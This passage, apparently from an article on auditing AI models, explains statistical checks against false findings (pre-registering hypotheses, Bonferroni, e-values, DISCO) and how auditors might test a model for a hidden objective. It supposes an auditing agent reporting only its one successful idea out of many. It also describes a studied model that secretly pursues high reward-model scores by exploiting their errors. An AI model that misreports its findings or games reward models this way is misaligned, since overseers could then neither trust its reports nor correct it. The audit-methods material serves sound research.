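| Calculating the group statistic | It can't affect the arithmetic, but it could suggest an unsuitable group or statistic |

The software should record each hypothesis before testing it. Otherwise an agent could try 20 ideas, report only the one that worked and apply a significance threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.0025. People still have to decide whether a penalty for career gaps is justified for the job.

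### When the suspected fault is a hidden objective

A paired test works for unfair decisions because the auditor knows that changing an irrelevant detail should not change the decision. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no such rule, and can't write one prompt with the objective and another without it, because the objective is in the model and could affect almost any kind of response.

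A partial substitute is to work out how the model would behave if it had the suspected objective, then test this on new prompts. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind, found that agents' findings need this kind of check. They had language models look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as an image generator drawing mostly cats of one colour. Without statistical tests, between about 40 per cent and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method.

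The researchers then used half of each method's queries to find patterns and the other half to test them. This brought the share of false findings close to the target of 10 per cent but reduced the number of true findings by 36 per cent on average. Their method, DISCO, found more true patterns than comparable methods with the same target.

The correction they used is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the share of findings that are false, not the chance of making any false finding. It converts the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong by chance, into a measure of evidence called an e-value:

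e = κp^(κ − 1)

The auditor sets κ between 0 and 1 in advance. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 gives an e-value of 50. With 20 hypotheses and a target of 10 per cent, the basic version accepts a set of findings if the number of findings times their smallest e-value is at least 20/0.1 = 200. Findings with e-values of 50 would therefore pass only in a set of four or more. The guarantee holds even when the hypotheses overlap, which suits agents that propose several versions of the same idea.

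Confirming a pattern still doesn't identify the objective behind it. Tests like these could confirm that Anthropic's chocolate-recommending model promotes bottled water, but both a commercial bias and the model's real objective, getting high scores from reward models, would explain that habit. The auditor needs a case where the two explanations predict different behaviour. For example, the auditor could repeat Anthropic's test with newly invented reward-model errors that have no commercial value. A version of the model without the special training should not start to exploit them.

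Agents may be poor at choosing such cases. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested 11 language models on discovering hidden rules, and all of them tended to choose tests that would confirm their current hypothesis. Outside auditors also rarely have an unaltered version of the target to compare it with. Without one, they would have to compare the target's responses to prompts where the suspected objective should matter with its responses to prompts where it should not.
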